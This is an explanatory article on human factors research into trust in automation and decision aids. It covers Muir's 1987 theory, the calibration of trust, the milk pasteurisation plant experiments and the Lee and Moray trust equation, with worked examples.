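# Why users distrust decision aids: research on trust in automation from Muir (1987) to software agents

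## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field in which psychologists and engineers study how people work with machines. Much of the research on it is about people ignoring or switching off systems that would help them, or leaving faulty systems to run unwatched. In this literature, automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. A decision aid is software that gives a person advice, a warning or a recommended choice but leaves the decision to them.

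In the early 1980s, operators at one automated plant switched the process back to manual control at night unless a manager was there to see. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge reported the case briefly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), without figures on how well the plant ran either way. She observed that companies install automatic controllers because they do the job better than operators, so the plant probably ran less well under manual control. She attributed the operators' behaviour mainly to the nature of their job rather than to faults in the equipment. Operators who practise their skill know that they can take over when they must, while those who only watch have a job that is both very boring and very responsible, and they lose standing among their fellow workers.

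These operators left the controller running when a manager was present and switched it off when no manager was there. They presumably thought the same of it both times, so we can't tell from the story whether they trusted it.

### Supervisory control and the first remarks on trust

The operators were doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automatic system and can take over by hand. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague William Ferrell compared this to supervising staff, where the supervisor gives general directives, leaves the detail to others and receives a summary of the results. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report, gives the lift attendant as the simplest case. The doors close automatically, but the attendant presses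 "door open" on seeing a late passenger. In a power station, the supervisor repeats a longer cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the outcome. Monitoring involves small adjustments at short intervals, while lessons from the outcome take much longer to affect planning.

Decision aids for control rooms came from artificial intelligence. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described a decision aid as something that answers questions and gives advice. A person can also do this, as a coach does by shouting from the side of the track. The computer version was the expert system, a program that stores knowledge about a field, often as if-then rules. People first used expert systems for medical diagnosis, geological prospecting and configuring computers, where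 nobody had to decide in seconds. By 1984 engineers were planning them for nuclear plants and gas well blowouts, where time is short and lives and capital are at risk.

Automated systems made trust a design question because the person in charge could no longer check their decisions. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Something has to replace the missing check, and Sheridan had already suggested trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that supplied much of the field's present vocabulary, Lee and See credit him with arguing in 1975 that trust may govern dealings between people and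 automation as it does dealings between people.

Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 workshop report discussed trust in about two pages. They wrote that operators who do not trust the lower-level controls spend extra time checking them, and that beyond some point these operators prefer to do the task by hand and are more efficient that way. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real merits, so operators need to judge its trustworthiness accurately to divide the work well between themselves and the system. The editors were less sure about beginners. They expected novices to distrust a new system, but they also cited a 1982 finding that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer algorithm when they could do it better and faster themselves. They asked for research towards a theory of trust, which did not yet exist.

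In an early paper on military command and control, Sheridan also listed seven properties that bear on trust: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness (whether the system copes with variations of the task), understandability, explication of intent (whether the user can learn what the system will do next), familiarity and dependence. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) returned to the list and noted that the first five describe the machine, while familiarity and dependence describe its user. He added that researchers still had no agreed definition of trust.

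### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Part of the disagreement is about what sort of thing trust is. Lee and See found that some authors treated it as an expectation about what another party will do. Others, following a widely cited 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treated it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to that party, and a few identified it with the resulting state of vulnerability. To sort these out, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. They placed trust at the second step, defining it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or an automatic system, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who loses nothing by a wrong answer, or who can check every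 answer without effort, is not in such a situation and has no need to trust the source.

A doctor with a diagnostic program, for example, may believe that it has been right about most of her patients and that its rules resemble those in her textbooks. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, partly a matter of feeling, that the program will help her. She then intends to consult it about her next difficult patient. Her intention also depends on her workload, the risk she sees in the case, the effort of starting the program and her self-confidence (her belief in her own ability to do the task without it). A shortage of time or a mistake in setting up the program can still prevent her from consulting it.

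Lee and See also divided the information on which trust is based into three kinds: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is awkward to apply to machines, because trust between people depends heavily on loyalty and goodwill, and automation has no intentions. Lee and See answered that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people tend to attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway, particularly those that speak. On the first point, trusting a machine's purpose means trusting the company behind it, which seems right for a product whose maker may have interests of its own.

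Reliance is the behaviour of using a system or following its advice, and it doesn't always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust the controller but use it because the employer insists, which may be what happened at Bainbridge's plant when the managers were present. Some definitions don't fully separate trust from reliance. Sheridan's 2019 paper described trust as a propensity to use automation despite vulnerability and unpredictability, and allowed use itself to count as a measure of trust. By that measure, the operators at Bainbridge's plant would have trusted their controller under supervision and stopped trusting it when the managers went home. How often people switch a system off is good evidence about reliance, but establishing distrust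 also requires evidence of what they thought.

Reliance also affects trust. People who do not use a system see little of what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. Lee and See noted that this effect depends on the type of system. If an aid highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can observe it without acting on its suggestions. But an operator can learn how well a controller runs a pump only by letting it run the pump.

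### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

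False alarms are a common cause of disuse in their account, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, and one check in a thousand has a fault. In 100,000 checks, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults and sound falsely 999 times, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Operators who learn this from experience have some reason to respond slowly, but they will sometimes be slow to respond to a real fault.

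Lee and See defined overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. It may lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation fault. Trust that falls short of what a system can do is distrust (some authors call it undertrust), and may lead to disuse. Trust does not fully determine use, since a bored operator can switch off a controller that he trusts completely. Lee and See also conceded that treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, because many systems have several modes and people rely on them by degrees.

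### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Overtrust and distrust are both failures of calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Bonnie Muir made calibration the designer's goal in her 1987 theory. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) applied the idea in much the same form to software that classifies images.

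Sheridan, in his 1984 paper on decision aids, had a broader and more mathematical use for the word. He meant the agreement between what one model of the world represents and a reference, which could be the truth or another person's knowledge. If the model gives each possible state an expectation p and the reference gives it q, one of his measures is

C = Σ q log (q/p),

summed over all the states. C is zero when the two agree and rises as they diverge, so it really measures miscalibration. Sheridan did not apply the formula to trust, but it is easy to do so. For an aid that is right 90% of the time and a user who expects 60%, with logarithms to base 2, C is 0.9 log (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. If the user gives no chance at all to the aid's being right, C becomes infinite. Sheridan thought this sensible, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability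 that starts at zero.

Lee and See's version is a diagram that plots trust against capability, with good calibration on the diagonal. Unlike C, it distinguishes too much trust from too little. But it requires trust and capability to share a scale, and they usually do not. Nobody can say which answer on a ten-point trust questionnaire matches an aid that is right 90% of the time. Asking people how often they expect the aid to be right puts both on the same scale, but in Lee and See's terms this measures a belief, not an attitude.

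Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person's trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose a user has several aids whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%, but expects each to be right between 70% and 75% of the time. The user's average expectation may be about right, but it will not help them choose between the best aid and the worst.

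Specificity describes whether trust applies to a particular part or moment of a system's work, or to the system as a whole. With high functional specificity, a person can trust one function or mode of a system and doubt another. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in the system's capability as they occur, including those caused by a new situation, whereas with low temporal specificity it reflects only the system's capability over the long run.

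An invented example shows why specificity matters. An aid is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, while a person working without it is right in 75% of both. Over 100 cases of each kind, the person would get 150 right by always following the aid, 150 by never using it, and 165 by following it only in routine cases.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Overall |
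|---|---|---|---|
| The aid, always | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| The person, always | 75 | 75 | 75% |
| The aid in routine cases, the person in unusual ones | 90 | 75 | 82.5% |
| The person in routine cases, the aid in unusual ones | 75 | 60 | 67.5% |

More generally, if a person follows the aid in a share *a* of routine cases and a share *b* of unusual ones, the overall score is 75% plus 7.5 percentage points times (*a* − *b*). Trusting the aid more across the board raises *a* and *b* equally, so the score stays the same. Trust perfectly calibrated to the aid's overall accuracy of 75% doesn't raise the score either. The gain comes entirely from specific trust, which depends on being able to tell routine cases from unusual ones. A person who sorts the cases correctly four times in five scores 79.5%, and one who guesses scores 75%.

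The result also depends on how accurate the person is without the aid. If the person alone were right in only 55% of cases of each kind, following the aid in every case would score 75%, against 72.5% for following it only in routine cases, so the person would need to trust the aid more in both kinds of case. People who misjudge their own accuracy can therefore rely on an aid too much or too little, even when they have judged the aid correctly.

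## What did Muir argue in 1987?

Bonnie Muir was a doctoral student in Neville Moray's research group at the University of Toronto when she published *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987). She asked how to design decision aids so that people trust them as much as they deserve, and so use them when they should. Sheridan and Hennessy had asked for a theory of trust three years earlier. Muir built one by taking two theories of trust between people and extending them to machines. She gave a fuller version in *Trust in automation: Part I* (1994), which deals with operators who supervise automatic systems. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, traces empirical research on trust in machines to Moray's group, and to Muir's doctoral work in particular.

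### Barber's three expectations

In a 1983 book, the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations that people hold about each other and the world. He distinguished three, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a thesis that returns to Muir's theory and experiments. Persistence, the most general, is the expectation that the physical and biological world will go on behaving as it has and that the moral order of society will hold. Technical competence is the expectation that people can do their jobs. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people with a duty to others will put those others' interests before their own.

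A patient about to have an operation needs all three expectations. She expects the anaesthetic to work on her as it has on other people, the surgeon to be skilled, and the surgeon to have recommended the operation because she needs it rather than for the fee. She may have good grounds for one expectation but not another, because skill and conscientiousness don't always go together. Responsibility matters most to people who cannot judge competence for themselves. Few patients can tell whether an operation was necessary, and the operators in Bainbridge's account were in much the same position because they could not check a computer's decisions in time.

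Barber also divided competence into everyday routine performance, technical facility and expert knowledge. Muir combined these categories with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based behaviour (practised routine), rule-based behaviour (applying a known rule to a familiar kind of case) and knowledge-based behaviour (reasoning from an understanding of the system when no rule fits).

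Suppose a program recommends drug doses. Multiplying a standard dose by the patient's weight is routine, while reducing the dose for a patient with failing kidneys takes a rule. The programmers may not have written a rule for a patient who has failing kidneys, is pregnant and takes four other drugs. A doctor could sensibly trust the program in the first two cases but not the third. Lee and See later called this selective trust functional specificity.

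### Trust that grows in stages

Barber described what people expect when they trust, but Muir needed an account of how trust grows. She took it from the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who had published a model of trust in close relationships in 1985. In their model, trust begins with predictability, when a partner has behaved consistently enough for the other to guess what he will do next. As the couple go through situations in which one could have let the other down, they attend less to particular acts and more to each other's character, and trust comes to rest on dependability. Faith develops last. It allows them to "go beyond the available evidence" and feel sure of each other in situations for which their past may be a poor guide, such as a serious illness.

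Rempel and his colleagues had studied couples, so they had some evidence about trust between partners. But the order of the stages was an assumption of the model, according to Jieun Lee, and Muir had no evidence that it would hold for machines.

### The crossed table

Muir crossed the two theories in a table, with Barber's expectations as rows and Rempel's stages as columns. Each cell contains what a person expects of another party at that stage. In the 1994 version, which Jieun Lee reproduces, persistence takes up three rows (physical, biological and moral) and the entries are very general. For competence, the person expects that the other party behaves predictably, has a dependable nature, and will continue to be dependable. For a doctor using the dosing program, the nine cells might read as follows.

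| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The drug has affected similar patients in similar ways | The body handles the drug in a regular way that a program can model | The drug will affect future patients in the same way |
| Technical competence | The program's doses have kept this month's patients within the safe range | The program is good at dosing | The program will cope with kinds of patient that the doctor has never tried it on |
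| Fiduciary responsibility | The program has warned the doctor whenever a test result was missing | The designers built the program to put patients' safety first | The program will still put patients first after the next update |

The doctor can check the program's predictability against her records and infer its dependability from them. Faith is harder to calibrate because it concerns cases the records don't cover. She can find out whether the program works for a new kind of patient only by trying it on one.

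A decision aid can be predictable without being accurate. Suppose a patient needs 5 mg of a drug and the program recommends 5.5 mg, because it always recommends 10% too much. A doctor who has noticed this can divide every recommendation by 1.1 and get the right dose. If another program recommends 10% too much for half of patients and 10% too little for the rest, its recommendations are right on average, but she can't correct them.

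Muir changed the meaning of faith when she applied it to machines. For Rempel, faith is a feeling of security that a partner will go on caring. In Muir's version, as Jieun Lee explains it, faith means expecting a machine to perform in future situations for which its past behaviour provides no evidence. The column is still headed "faith in motives", but a doctor can have this sort of faith in a dosing program without supposing that it has motives. The other two stages needed less adjustment. Predictability became how consistently a machine acts in a given situation, and dependability became how far an operator can count on the machine as a whole.

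Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would develop through the stages in Rempel's order, but in the experiment she and Moray published in 1996, the order was reversed, with faith first. Jieun Lee matches the stages with three bases of trust that John Lee and Moray proposed in 1992: performance (predictability), process (dependability) and purpose (faith). John Lee and See later adopted these three terms. Purpose may be the hardest of the three to apply to machines, partly because it derives from the idea of a partner's motives.

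### Calibration as the designer's goal

A company selling a decision aid has reason to want customers to trust the aid as much as possible. Muir's goal, calibration, can mean lowering trust instead.

Some later researchers turned this goal into a rule of thumb. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about either police facial recognition or biometric payment. They argued that trust should generally be moderate to high, and treated the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. But the respondents had only watched a short video about the system, and the surveys did not measure how well it worked, so we can't tell from their answers whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

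Beltrão and colleagues summarise four recommendations Muir made for improving calibration. Designers should help users perceive how trustworthy an aid is, adjust their criterion of trustworthiness, and divide tasks between themselves and the aid. Designers should also find and correct the causes of poor calibration.

To help a doctor perceive how trustworthy the dosing program is, its designers could show her what each recommendation is based on, let her see how patients fare on the doses, and teach her how the program works. But she may still reject the program if her criterion for using it is too high. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases and knows that the program is right in 90%, but refuses to use it because she thinks a computer should be right in 99%. More information about the program's record will not change her mind, since she already knows the record. She needs a better standard,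 and the obvious one is her own accuracy.

The doctor stays in charge if she can decide how to divide the tasks between herself and the program. She could use the program for routine patients, dose the difficult ones herself, and change the division as results come in. This should improve the calibration of her trust, because she can try the program where a mistake would do least harm and see how it performs with each kind of patient. Her trainers could also look for the causes of poor calibration. If they found that she distrusts all the program's doses because of one bad recommendation for a child, they could show her its record with adults.

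Muir also suggested that people may start out biased towards mistrusting computers. Such a bias could persist because people who avoid a system learn little about it. Suppose two doctors are each right in 80% of cases and the program in 90%. One doctor expects the program to be right 70% of the time, so she never follows it and sees none of its doses in use. Her colleague expects 95%, follows it for 100 patients and sees it make mistakes with about ten of them. He will probably lower his estimate to about 90%, but she has no reason to change hers. In the 1994 paper Muir advised introducing new automation carefully, because early errors can create distrust that is hard to overcome.

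It is not clear that people generally have this bias. Kelly and colleagues describe a survey in which over 60% of air traffic controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new air traffic technology, while managers tended to expect controllers to distrust it. These are self-reports from one profession, and controllers may be warier of a particular new tool than of new technology in general. Still, the managers seem to have overestimated controllers' distrust.

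Muir's recommendation about understanding fits the history of Short-term Conflict Alert, a system that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may be about to come too close together. Controllers at several European centres have used it since the mid-1990s. It has known reliability problems, and designers have worked to reduce "nuisance" alerts about situations that the controller has already dealt with. Controllers nevertheless came to accept and rely on it. Kelly and colleagues concluded that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and clearly see its benefits. They may be right, but the case includes no comparison with controllers who did not understand the limitations.

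### What Muir knew and what she guessed

Muir's 1987 paper and its 1994 successor were both theoretical. Muir's own experiments appeared in a 1989 thesis and in the 1996 paper with Moray. The evidence for the 1987 argument therefore came mostly from research on trust between people, and Barber's contribution was a sociological analysis, not an experiment. Of the laboratory studies of trust in automation that Lee and See cite in support of the concept, only a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry is older than Muir's paper.

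Several of Muir's claims were conjectures in 1987: that trust in machines consists of Barber's three expectations, that it grows in the order Rempel proposed, that people start with a bias against computers, and that the four recommendations improve calibration. Experiments can't show whether designers ought to aim for calibration, but they can test the assumption behind that goal, which is that trust affects whether people use a machine. Nobody can observe trust directly. Kelly and colleagues call it an intervening variable, an internal state that stands between a person's circumstances and behaviour. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how much they trust something.

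### When there is no right answer

Judging how far an aid deserves trust requires someone who can tell when it is right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as a general aim for this reason. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. A program correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was justified in trusting the program's measurement, but this does not settle whether taking the path was a good decision. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might have been better.

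Benk and Sokol call a problem "small-world" when its options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, and "large-world" when some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. They add that an aid can change what its user wants, which also changes the standard for judging the aid.

Drug dosing involves both sorts of problem. If the aim is to keep the level of a drug in the blood within a known range, a blood test will show whether the dose was right. But a very old patient may have to decide whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects, and it makes little sense to call a program right about such questions 90% of the time. Benk and Sokol argue that decision theory can handle these cases only once someone has settled what the outcomes are and how much each is worth, which is often the hardest part of the decision. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems,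 but they object that researchers have carried it from industrial control into medicine, law and personal advice without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

### Can a machine be responsible?

Fiduciary responsibility is the hardest part of Muir's theory to apply to a machine. A surgeon can put a patient's interests before her own, but a dosing program of the kind Muir had in mind has no interests to set aside. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports a view that follows from this: people can rely on technology but cannot trust it, because moral considerations do not influence what it does. In this argument, relying on something means expecting it to work, as one expects a chair to hold one's weight.

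Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that air traffic controllers do not think in terms of trusting their systems. Controllers ask whether a system works, and if it fails in a critical way, they will not use it again. British engineers tested Short-term Conflict Alert extensively and surveyed controllers' opinions of it, and none of the resulting reports uses the word "trust".

Most of Muir's theory survives this objection, since neither competence nor her version of faith requires a machine to have motives. She and Moray expected competence to matter more than responsibility, and in their experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. But the operators were running a simulated plant in which nobody stood to gain at their expense, so responsibility had little chance to matter. It may matter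 more for software agents, which act for their users. Later writers applied Muir's advice to these agents.

Lee and See reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so the responsibility lies with people. *Who to Trust, How and Why* gives a similar answer, the "duality of trust", in which users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Suppose a drug company supplies the dosing program, and for one patient in fifty the program recommends the company's own drug when a cheaper one would work as well. Every recommendation is safe and effective, so a doctor who looks only at how her patients fare will find nothing wrong, and she will be right to think the program competent. But if she also expects it to put her patients' interests before the company's, she will be wrong, even though the program has no motives. Trust in the supplier is still no substitute for trust in the product,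 because an honest company can sell a program with faults that nobody intended.

Another reply is that people respond to computers socially, in ways that resemble their responses to other people, as Clifford Nass and his colleagues found. Lee and See describe research in which computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to people with dominant personalities, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive people. Psychologists had already proposed that people are drawn to others with personalities like their own, and people seemed to be drawn to software in the same way.

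People will also judge the moral qualities of a machine when researchers ask them to. The trust questionnaire that Beltrão and colleagues used includes benevolence, defined as the perception that a technology acts in the user's best interest even without obligation or reward. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated human and robot advisers on a questionnaire that separates moral trust from trust in the adviser's capacities. Their overall trust was somewhat higher on average for the humans (4.49) than for the robots (4.08). The evidence for this difference was modest, with a Bayes factor of 2.6, meaning the data were 2.6 times as likely if the type of adviser mattered as if it did not. Trust in the advisers' capacities did not differ overall, but when the advice was to act rather than to do nothing, participants trusted the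 robots' capacities more (5.15 against 4.66).

Findings of this kind justify including responsibility in a theory of what users expect, but they do not show that the expectations are correct, as calibration requires. Social responses can even make calibration harder. The word "definitely" is not evidence of how accurate a dosing program is. Nass and his colleagues measured how much people liked and accepted software, but if the effect extends to trust, a dominant doctor and a submissive one who both use the "definitely" version will trust it to different degrees. Since the program is equally accurate for both, at least one of them has misjudged it.

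## What happens to trust when an automatic system makes errors?

Muir and Moray wanted to find out whether people's trust in a machine changes with how well it works, and whether that trust affects how they use it. They needed a machine they could make fail on demand and operators who were free to switch it off, so they used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. John Lee and Moray also studied faults with a plant of this kind, and a team from Japan and the United States later rebuilt the simulation to repeat Muir and Moray's work.

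### The milk plant

Jieun Lee, a member of that team, describes the rebuilt plant in her thesis. The screen shows a diagram of vats, pipes, a pump and a heater, with their current readings. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and the pump sends it through the heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C passes into the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste.

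Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as they can without letting the main vat run dry, which would shut down the plant. They always control the heater by hand, setting the flow and temperature of the steam. They can also control the pump by hand, typing in a flow rate, or switch on an automatic controller that matches the pump rate to the incoming flow of milk. A score on the screen shows what share of the milk leaving the main vat has ended up pasteurised.

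After a run, operators answer questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100 mm line labelled "not at all" at one end and "extremely high" at the other, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. They also answer questions about the pump's competence, responsibility, predictability and dependability, and about their faith in it.

The team ran the rebuilt plant with twelve male students, and again with twelve engineering students, half of them women. Three students in the first group and two in the second let the vat run dry, so the results come from the remaining nine in the first group and ten in the second. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Jieun Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports the first group's results.

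The pump controller runs the pump instead of advising the operator, but its users face much the same choice as users of a decision aid. They can rely on a machine that may be wrong or do the work themselves.

### Which errors lowered trust

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported two experiments with graduate students, some with experience of process control or thermodynamics and others from engineering departments. There were very few participants; Jieun Lee lists six men for the experiment that her team repeated. Participants trained for seven sessions, had to reach a score of 80%, and could earn a bonus.

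The pump might not deliver the flow it was set to deliver, or its display might show the wrong flow. The control and the display could each have no error, a constant error or a variable error, which made nine pumps in all. In the rebuilt plant, a constant error always makes the value 10% too high, so a request for 20 litres a second produces 22. A variable error is random, with a standard deviation of 2%, so the same request usually produces between 19.2 and 20.8.

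Muir and Moray's operators trusted a pump or display most when it was exact, less when it had a constant error, and least when its error varied. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A wrong reading on the display, for example, need not spoil any milk. Their trust therefore depended on more than the plant's output. This may have been reasonable, because they needed the display to judge what the pump was doing, and a harmless fault may be a sign of a worse one.

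Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another of its functions, but not in an independent component of the same plant. Jieun Lee saw some of this spread of distrust among her engineering students. They rated their trust in the pump's control at 80.8 when the display was accurate and at 69.0 when it had a variable error, although the display did not affect the pump's operation. The men showed no such effect.

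Muir and Moray also found a high correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Monitoring trusted automation less is sensible if trust is roughly right, but people are then most likely to miss a fault in the automation they trust most.

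The link between trust and use was weaker in the rebuilt plant. The correlation was 0.31 among the men and 0.09 among the engineering students, and the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The engineering students reported trusting the pump in 75 of 90 runs but preferred the automatic controller in only 27. The word "pump" may partly explain this gap, because the pump also moves the milk in manual mode. An operator can trust it to deliver 20 litres a second and still want to set that rate manually. Self-confidence also affects the choice between manual and automatic control.

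Muir and Moray's conclusion that trust rests mainly on competence is less secure than it looks. In the men's data, responsibility predicted overall trust better than competence did for eight of the nine pumps. But the questions about responsibility covered how far the pump performed the task it was designed for and kept up the volume of milk, which has little to do with responsibility in Barber's sense of putting others' interests first. The questions about competence covered whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow. Unsurprisingly, the two sets of answers were correlated, at 0.64 to 0.97. Neither experiment could really separate competence from the responsibility Barber described.

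### An equation for trust

Muir and Moray compared trust in one pump with trust in another, while Lee and Moray (1992) looked at how trust changes from one trial to the next. Operators rated their trust as faults came and went. Trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered over later trials, but not to its old level. If the fault continued, trust still began to rise after reaching a low point.

Lee and Moray summarised these changes in what they called a trust transfer function. In engineering, a transfer function describes how the output of a system responds over time to its inputs, as the temperature of a room responds to a heater. Here the inputs are faults and performance, and the output is trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the United States Air Force, give the equation as

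T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1).

T is the operator's trust, on a scale from 1 to 10. t is the current trial, and t−1 is the one before it. P is the performance of the operator and the automation together, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Raeth and Reising added a code of 0 for no fault.

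In the equation, a fault of size 3 immediately lowers trust by 3 × 0.740, or 2.22 points, even if performance stays the same. Performance would have to fall by about 36 percentage points to have the same immediate effect. Muir and Moray's operators also lost trust over errors that did no harm to output, and the equation gives a rough estimate of how much such errors lower trust.

Take an operator whose plant has been running at 80% performance without faults. The equation settles at a trust of 9.11. A fault of size 3 then appears for one trial, and performance holds at 80%. Trust on that trial is

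0.570 × 9.11 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 80 − 0.013 × 80 = 6.89.

On the next trial the fault has gone, and trust is

0.570 × 6.89 + 0.296 × 3 + 0.062 × 80 − 0.013 × 80 = 8.74.

The plus sign before the previous fault offsets part of the lower trust that carries over from the previous trial, so it is not a reward for having failed. Without this term, 57% of the loss in trust would remain on the next trial; with it, only 17% remains. After that, the remaining loss shrinks by 43% per trial.

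A fault will usually hurt performance too. The table also includes a case in which performance drops to 60% during the faulty trial, and another in which the fault is permanent but performance recovers from 60% to 70% and then to 80% as the operator learns to work around it.

| Trial | One faulty trial, performance unchanged | One faulty trial, performance drops to 60% | Permanent fault, performance drops and recovers |
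|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault appears) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

With the permanent fault, trust keeps falling for a trial and then rises a little, but it levels off at about 6.0. This resembles what Lee and Moray observed. Lee and See similarly describe trust declining until operators understand a permanent fault and learn to accommodate it.

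The equation looks back only one trial because including earlier trials did not improve its fit to the data, according to Raeth and Reising, who got the explanation from Moray. Lee and Moray first fitted a model with only the current trial, then added the previous trial, then the one before that, and so on. John Lee found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials, but one earlier trial is enough to account for this because the previous trial's trust already reflects older faults.

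The equation fits less well with Lee and Moray's finding that trust did not fully recover after a fault, because it always returns trust to its old level if the fault goes away and performance recovers. It also gives a trust of 11.4 for a plant that runs perfectly, which is off the scale. It is best read as a description of changes over a few trials within the range of faults and performance that Lee and Moray tested. The fault codes are also rough, because a step from 2 to 3 means ten percentage points and a step from 3 to 4 means five.

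Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation in fighter aircraft, where software could predict a pilot's trust and decide how much work to take over. They lengthened the equation's memory, added a term for danger and extended the fault codes to cover total failure. In a simulated mission with seven failures, predicted trust fell as low as 14% for an inexperienced pilot and 19% for an experienced one. No pilots took part, and the two figures differ because Raeth and Reising assumed that inexperienced pilots give more weight to recent events.

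### Constant and unpredictable errors

Operators who notice a constant error can correct for it, as the doctor could with the program that always recommended 10% too much, but they can't correct for a random one. Lee and See concluded from several experiments, including Muir and Moray's, that a fault's predictability affects trust as much as its size does, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one.

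The results from the rebuilt plant only partly support this. The averages below come from the overall trust ratings that Jieun Lee reports for each of the nine pumps.

| Error | In the display: men | In the display: engineering students | In the control: men | In the control: engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Constant | 79.0 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
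| Variable | 74.9 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

For the display, both groups showed the order that Muir and Moray found, and the difference between an accurate display and a variable one was statistically significant in both. For pump control, ratings were lowest with the constant error, and the variable error does not seem to have lowered them, although these differences were not significant.

The sizes of the errors may explain this. The constant error was 10% and the variable one typically about 2%, and three of the twelve men did not notice any errors. The men also lost more milk with the constant error in control, scoring 90.8% against 95.1% with the variable error. The engineering students scored 83.6% against 89.2%. An unpredictable error may well be worse than a constant one of the same size, but an error that hardly anyone notices will not lower trust much, however random it is.

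### How distrust can outlast the fault

Operators who switch to manual control no longer see what the controller does, so they can't tell when someone has repaired it. Lee and See offer this as one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment. The equation does not account for this because it has no term for whether the controller was running.

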